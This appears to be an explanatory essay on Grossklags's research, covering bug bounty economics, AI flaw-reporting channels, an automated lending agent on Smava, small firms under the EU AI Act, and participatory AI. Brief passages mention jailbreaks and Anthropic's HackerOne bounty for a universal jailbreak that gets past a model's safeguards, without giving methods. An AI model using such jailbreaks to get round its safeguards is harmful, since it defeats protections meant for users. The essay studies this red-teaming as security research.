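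Oyama and colleagues ask whether deposits, caps and demands for proof benefit vendors. They start from a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which expert finders and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. To this they add a cost of taking part, which represents these rules, and a cost to the vendor of processing reports. Experts join until the expected payoff from searching equals the cost of taking part. Attackers never use the platform, so they don't bear that cost.

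Stricter rules therefore leave the vendor with fewer reports to process, but attackers face less competition and win more of the races. In the main example, a higher cost of taking part reduces the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If processing reports costs nothing, the vendor's total costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 because of the extra breaches. Stricter rules lower the vendor's total costs only if the processing burden exceeds about 0.21 per unit of the experts' search effort. At a burden of 0.4, costs fall from 16.8 to 15.7.

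That result applies to a vendor that leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its bounty never gains from the rules, because it can reduce the number of finders itself by paying less. The platform may not notice any harm, since each remaining expert wins more often and the average success rate rises.

Oyama and colleagues describe the 2016 model as the closest earlier attempt to model the cost of handling reports. That model has no attackers, so it cannot show the danger of driving good finders away. Their own model includes attackers but, as they acknowledge, no invalid reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of anti-spam rules. A full account of the flood of reports produced with AI would need both attackers and invalid reports. Oyama and colleagues also cite the Chromium and Firefox study as a reason for caution, because losing experts matters less if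 attackers are looking for different flaws from the ones experts find.

A vendor can be sure a bug bounty rule has helped if it saves more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. Suppose a rule saves a vendor €200,000 a year but leads to two fewer valid severe reports. If a breach costs €80,000, the rule was worthwhile even if attackers exploited both unreported flaws, because the breaches would cost €160,000 in total. If a breach costs €1 million, this test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find either flaw.

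Even a valid report protects nobody until the software's maintainers fix the flaw. Where maintainers already have more valid reports than they can handle, a bounty for another one does little for users. The money would do more good if it paid for repairs, which Laszka and Grossklags proposed that insurers fund.

### What counts as a bug in an AI model?

A bounty program has to define what it will pay for, which is harder for an AI model than for ordinary software. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a safety, security or similar policy, whether explicit or implicit. They define an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Under their definition of a flaw, a model can have one even though its code works as written, and whether a report is valid may depend on how the developer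 interprets its own policy.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The bounty channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered vulnerabilities in each company's own systems, and OpenAI had a separate form for harmful content. Google defined four categories of prompt-based attacks, but its bounty program covered only three and sent reports of content violations elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the existing channels or which one applied to a given flaw.

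The remedies in the 2016 model work less well when a bounty program's scope is unclear. A finder who can't tell whether a flaw qualifies can't avoid filing an invalid report by checking more carefully, so a charge for invalid reports would penalize unlucky finders as well as careless ones. Checking also takes longer when an AI model's answers vary, because a prompt that gets past its safeguards once may fail the next ten times.

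Some flaws affect many developers' models at once. Recipients don't share reports by default, so a finder has to send a separate report to each company, and the forms require different information. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while the one from MITRE ATLAS, a security project that accepts reports on any AI system, had 53. The finder does this extra work, although most of the benefit goes to the developers and their users. Longpre and colleagues built a shared form, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a finder send one report to several developers and databases. This saves the finder work, but each developer still has to check the reports it receives.

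## Grossklags's research on AI systems and their regulation

Some of Grossklags's publications on AI are technical. TUM's list of his publications includes a 2024 benchmark of data protection vulnerabilities in language models that developers have adapted for particular uses. His work closest to the economics of security deals with incentives and side effects. An early example concerns a simple automated agent in a credit market.

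### How an automated agent changed a lending market

In *Trading Agent Kills Market Information*, Böhme and Grossklags (2013) studied Smava.de, Germany's largest platform for loans between private individuals. Borrowers posted an amount, an interest rate and a term, along with a credit grade and other verified facts. They could also add a picture and a description of their plans, but nobody verified these. Lenders decided whether to fund part of the loan, in units of €250.

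On 15 July 2009, Smava introduced an agent that showed borrowers what interest rate would get them a loan immediately. Many lenders had already instructed the platform to fund certain loans automatically, and the agent matched borrowers with these standing offers without using descriptions or pictures. Borrowers could still post an application the old way and wait for lenders to read it.

Böhme and Grossklags treat a borrower's decision to write a description as a coordination problem. Lenders don't know how much a description reveals about a borrower, so they judge its value by how much other borrowers write. If everyone writes one, a borrower who leaves it out looks less creditworthy. If nobody does, lenders assume descriptions are worthless, and writing one is a waste of effort. Both situations are stable, like high and low levels of protection in the weakest-link game.

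The agent could move the market from one to the other. Borrowers who use it have no reason to write a description, and lenders can't directly tell their loans from the rest. As the average description gets shorter, lenders attach less value to descriptions in general. Once enough borrowers use the agent, even those who don't use it have little reason to write one.

To test this, Böhme and Grossklags compared applications from the three months before July 2009 with applications from the three months after.

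| | Before | After, all loans | After, old method only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 380 | 551 | 378 |
| Median length of description, in characters | 456 | 271 | 332 |
| Applications with the borrower's own picture | 25.5% | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| Average interest rate | 10.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Descriptions became shorter and pictures rarer even among borrowers who kept to the old method. The figures imply that about four of the 173 borrowers who used the agent added a picture. The regression estimates imply that, for loans of the same size, interest rate, category and credit grade, descriptions were about 47% shorter once the agent was available, and a further 29% shorter if the borrower used it. For pictures, using the agent mattered more than having it available.

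The authors found no sign of a steady trend over the period, which is evidence against a gradual change in habits as the explanation. Borrowers' own choice between the two methods also seems unlikely to explain the pattern. Those who liked to write at length had the most reason to keep the old method, which should have made descriptions in that group longer. Still, a comparison around a single date can't rule out another change at about the same time, such as the platform attracting a different kind of borrower as it grew.

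The study did not measure any harm, although the paper's title suggests it. Interest rates on Smava fell while comparable bank rates stayed at 5.1%. This was good for borrowers, but lenders may have been underestimating the risk. Only default rates could show whether they were, and those would not be known until the loans matured three to five years later. Shorter descriptions also protect borrowers' privacy.

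Automation does not always remove information from a market, either. *Reintermediation in FinTech*, a later study co-written by Sergei Davydenko of the University of Toronto, found that most lenders in peer-to-peer markets had become passive and automatically funded most of the loans on offer. But the platforms continued to publish detailed information about loans, and some lenders still chose loans themselves. The study argues that publishing this information keeps the platforms honest, because active lenders can check the platforms' work.

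Böhme and Grossklags extend their argument to other markets and to online communities. They warn that automation can have an "avalanche effect" even if it is optional and only some people use it. A natural inference is that today's AI could have the same effect. If many job applicants let AI write their cover letters, employers may stop reading cover letters, including those applicants wrote themselves.

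### Small companies under the EU AI Act

Regulation can make companies consider harms to others, provided they know what it requires. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It places extensive duties on those who develop "high-risk" systems (providers) and those who use them (deployers).

In *Uncertainty as a Primary Barrier for Trustworthy AI*, Jarvers, Ullstein and Grossklags (2025) examined what the Act meant for small and medium-sized AI companies in Germany. They surveyed 21 companies and conducted 13 interviews with people at such companies and elsewhere in the industry. The companies were short of time, money and staff. Their size and experience with compliance affected how well they thought they could implement the Act.

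Even so, Jarvers and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was uncertainty, caused by ambiguous definitions, the Act's unclear scope and too little guidance. Companies responded by delaying compliance work, changing products to reduce their obligations, and often seeking outside expertise and certification.

Delaying compliance can be rational. Suppose it costs €100,000 to make a product compliant, and there is a 50% chance that later guidance will show the product is not high-risk. A company that waits pays only if the duties turn out to apply. Even if rushing the work later costs €130,000, the expected cost of waiting is €65,000. Waiting remains cheaper unless the late work would cost more than €200,000. The company's calculation leaves out the people affected by the product, who go without the protection in the meantime.

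A company that changes a product to avoid obligations reduces the risk if it removes a risky feature, but not if it only rewrites the product's stated purpose. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) that the AI Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. Vague rules can therefore lead cautious companies to spend too much on compliance and opportunistic ones to spend too little.

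A sample of 21 companies can't show how common these problems are. If 14 of 21 randomly chosen companies reported a problem, the true share could plausibly be between 45% and 83%. The interviews can show how uncertainty leads to delay, but they are weaker evidence that uncertainty matters more than a lack of money. The two are also hard to separate, because a company that can afford a legal department is less uncertain.

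Studies of other samples support the general finding. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a qualitative study of providers and deployers, found an "Atmosphere of Uncertainty and Fear", although some participants welcomed the Act. For the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, researchers classified 628 German AI startups by risk. The share of high-risk startups was well above what the European Commission had originally assumed. Missing details made classification difficult even for human reviewers.

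Jarvers and colleagues suggest that researchers could help by writing best-practice guidelines. The companies are interested in certification, which suggests that they would also value a definite answer from an authority. Guidelines and certification would make waiting less advantageous, because a company would know sooner whether its spending was necessary.

When the study appeared, many of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, confirms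 that the Act applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028.

Several duties do apply in December 2026. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency rules have applied since 2 August, including the duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also lists a ban from 2 December on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

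The postponement could reduce uncertainty, because it gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for complying with the Act. But it also rewarded the companies that had put off complying, and they may now expect another extension. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time.

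### A say for the people affected

Job applicants and students rarely choose the AI systems that assess them. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (2025), which Grossklags co-wrote with Ullstein, Jarvers and others, examines whether the Act gives such people a say. It compares the Act's binding articles with its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but have no legal force of their own.

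Twelve of the Act's 180 recitals propose some form of participation by people who use an AI system or are affected by it. Eight suggest informing people, and five suggest consulting or involving them, with one suggesting both. Most of the consultation proposals are missing from the binding text. One recital says providers should involve outside stakeholders in choosing safeguards "when relevant", but the article on risk management doesn't mention this. Another says deployers could involve stakeholders in assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights, but the corresponding article doesn't mention this either. The only article that explicitly calls for stakeholder participation concerns voluntary codes of conduct.

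EU data protection law goes somewhat further, requiring an organization that assesses a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". That wording leaves the organization much discretion, but the rule shows that EU law can include a duty to consult.

Ullstein and colleagues then looked for duties that companies could fulfill better with outside help. They found 29 relevant passages on risk management, data, information for users, resilience testing and impact assessment. For example, a provider has to identify foreseeable risks, and the people exposed to those risks may know of some that its engineers would miss.

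Their example of resilience testing is close to Grossklags's work on bug bounties. Anthropic recruited 405 people through HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. Ullstein and colleagues cite the bug hunter study Grossklags co-wrote to support their point that pay should match the time participants spend. They also question whether such a program counts as participation or merely outsources technical work.

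In another example, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries helped build machine translation data for over 30 African languages. They supplied the data and also shaped decisions about it. But the project had a free-rider problem, because companies could profit from the open data without supporting the community that made it.

The group has also designed a procedure for impact assessments. The Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess which groups a system could harm and to say how they will handle complaints and other problems. The EU's AI Office is supposed to provide a template, but none existed when Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026) presented their own in *Proposing PaFRIA*. They revised it repeatedly with deployers, experts and people affected by AI, and derived design principles from six groups of tensions that emerged along the way.

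The Technical University of Munich's *Teaching at the Professorship of Cyber Trust* describes an assessment procedure that researchers developed for several groups of stakeholders, including students, and used to examine the effects of software that supervises online exams. The risks include discrimination and intrusion into students' private and family life. A university considering such software might easily count the savings on supervision and overlook these risks.

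Such assessments depend on ordinary people's ability to identify risks. In a separate project, the research group designed three methods for beginners and had about ten groups try each on the same scenario, in which anyone could build their own AI companion.

### What the public thinks of AI

Grossklags and his co-authors have also studied public attitudes to AI across countries. TUM lists a 2024 comparison of attitudes to facial analysis in Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States, and a 2025 study of how laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan see the future role of generative AI. The main finding of a 2022 paper is given in its title, *AI-competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*. Ignorance of AI therefore can't fully explain opposition to the technology.

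The group also held discussions with citizens of Nigeria, Japan, India, Bolivia, Mexico and Germany. Participants considered what role generative AI and facial processing should have in a desirable future, and where people should not use them. They mapped possible consequences, chose the ones most worth discussing and evaluated their impact.

Ullstein and colleagues contrast this approach with a survey in which the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked 1,000 demographically representative Americans about the risks of language models. Only six of them attended the follow-up meeting with OpenAI. Small discussions are better for uncovering harms that developers have overlooked, and large surveys for measuring how many people share a concern. Neither can easily represent everyone affected by a system used around the world.

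### Does consultation change a developer's incentives?

An organization can learn about a harm without having to pay for it. Suppose exam software saves a university €100,000 a year but causes students harm they would value at €150,000. Consultation may reveal the harm, but the university still saves €100,000 by using the software. Its incentives change only if students can refuse the software, the university has to compensate them, or a regulator can penalize it.

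Bondre, writing for TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, similarly objects that even well-designed consultations struggle to conclude "don't build this", because that would threaten the economic and professional interests that make the consultations possible. Bondre cites the analysis by Ullstein and colleagues as evidence that the AI Act does little to correct this.

Research on attitudes can also help a company win acceptance for a product without changing it. The Technical University of Munich announced that Google was funding a project led by Grossklags on "understanding attitudes and promoting acceptance" of AI-assisted content moderation. The project also covers how effective such moderation is, so its findings could either support or weaken the case for using it.

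Ullstein and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say the Act missed an opportunity to create incentives for involving the public, and recommend building such incentives into the technical standards that will support it. They also note that information can help outsiders hold companies to account. But researchers and civil society groups have no access to the technical documentation the Act requires, which limits what they can check.

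Participation can benefit the developer too. Researchers working with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that distributes donated food, consulted donors, recipients and volunteers about a system for allocating donations. They reasoned that people would be more willing to keep using the service if it respected their needs. Developers have this incentive because donors and volunteers can leave. It is much weaker when the people affected are students who have to sit an exam or applicants who need a job.

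A good test of PaFRIA would be whether it changes deployers' decisions. Researchers could compare how often organizations abandon or modify a system after a participatory assessment and after an ordinary one. They could also use game theory to estimate how large a penalty would make a developer act on what participants said. The Technical University of Munich's research portal lists three 2026 publications for Grossklags. They cover other subjects, and none of their titles refers to applying the economics of security to AI.
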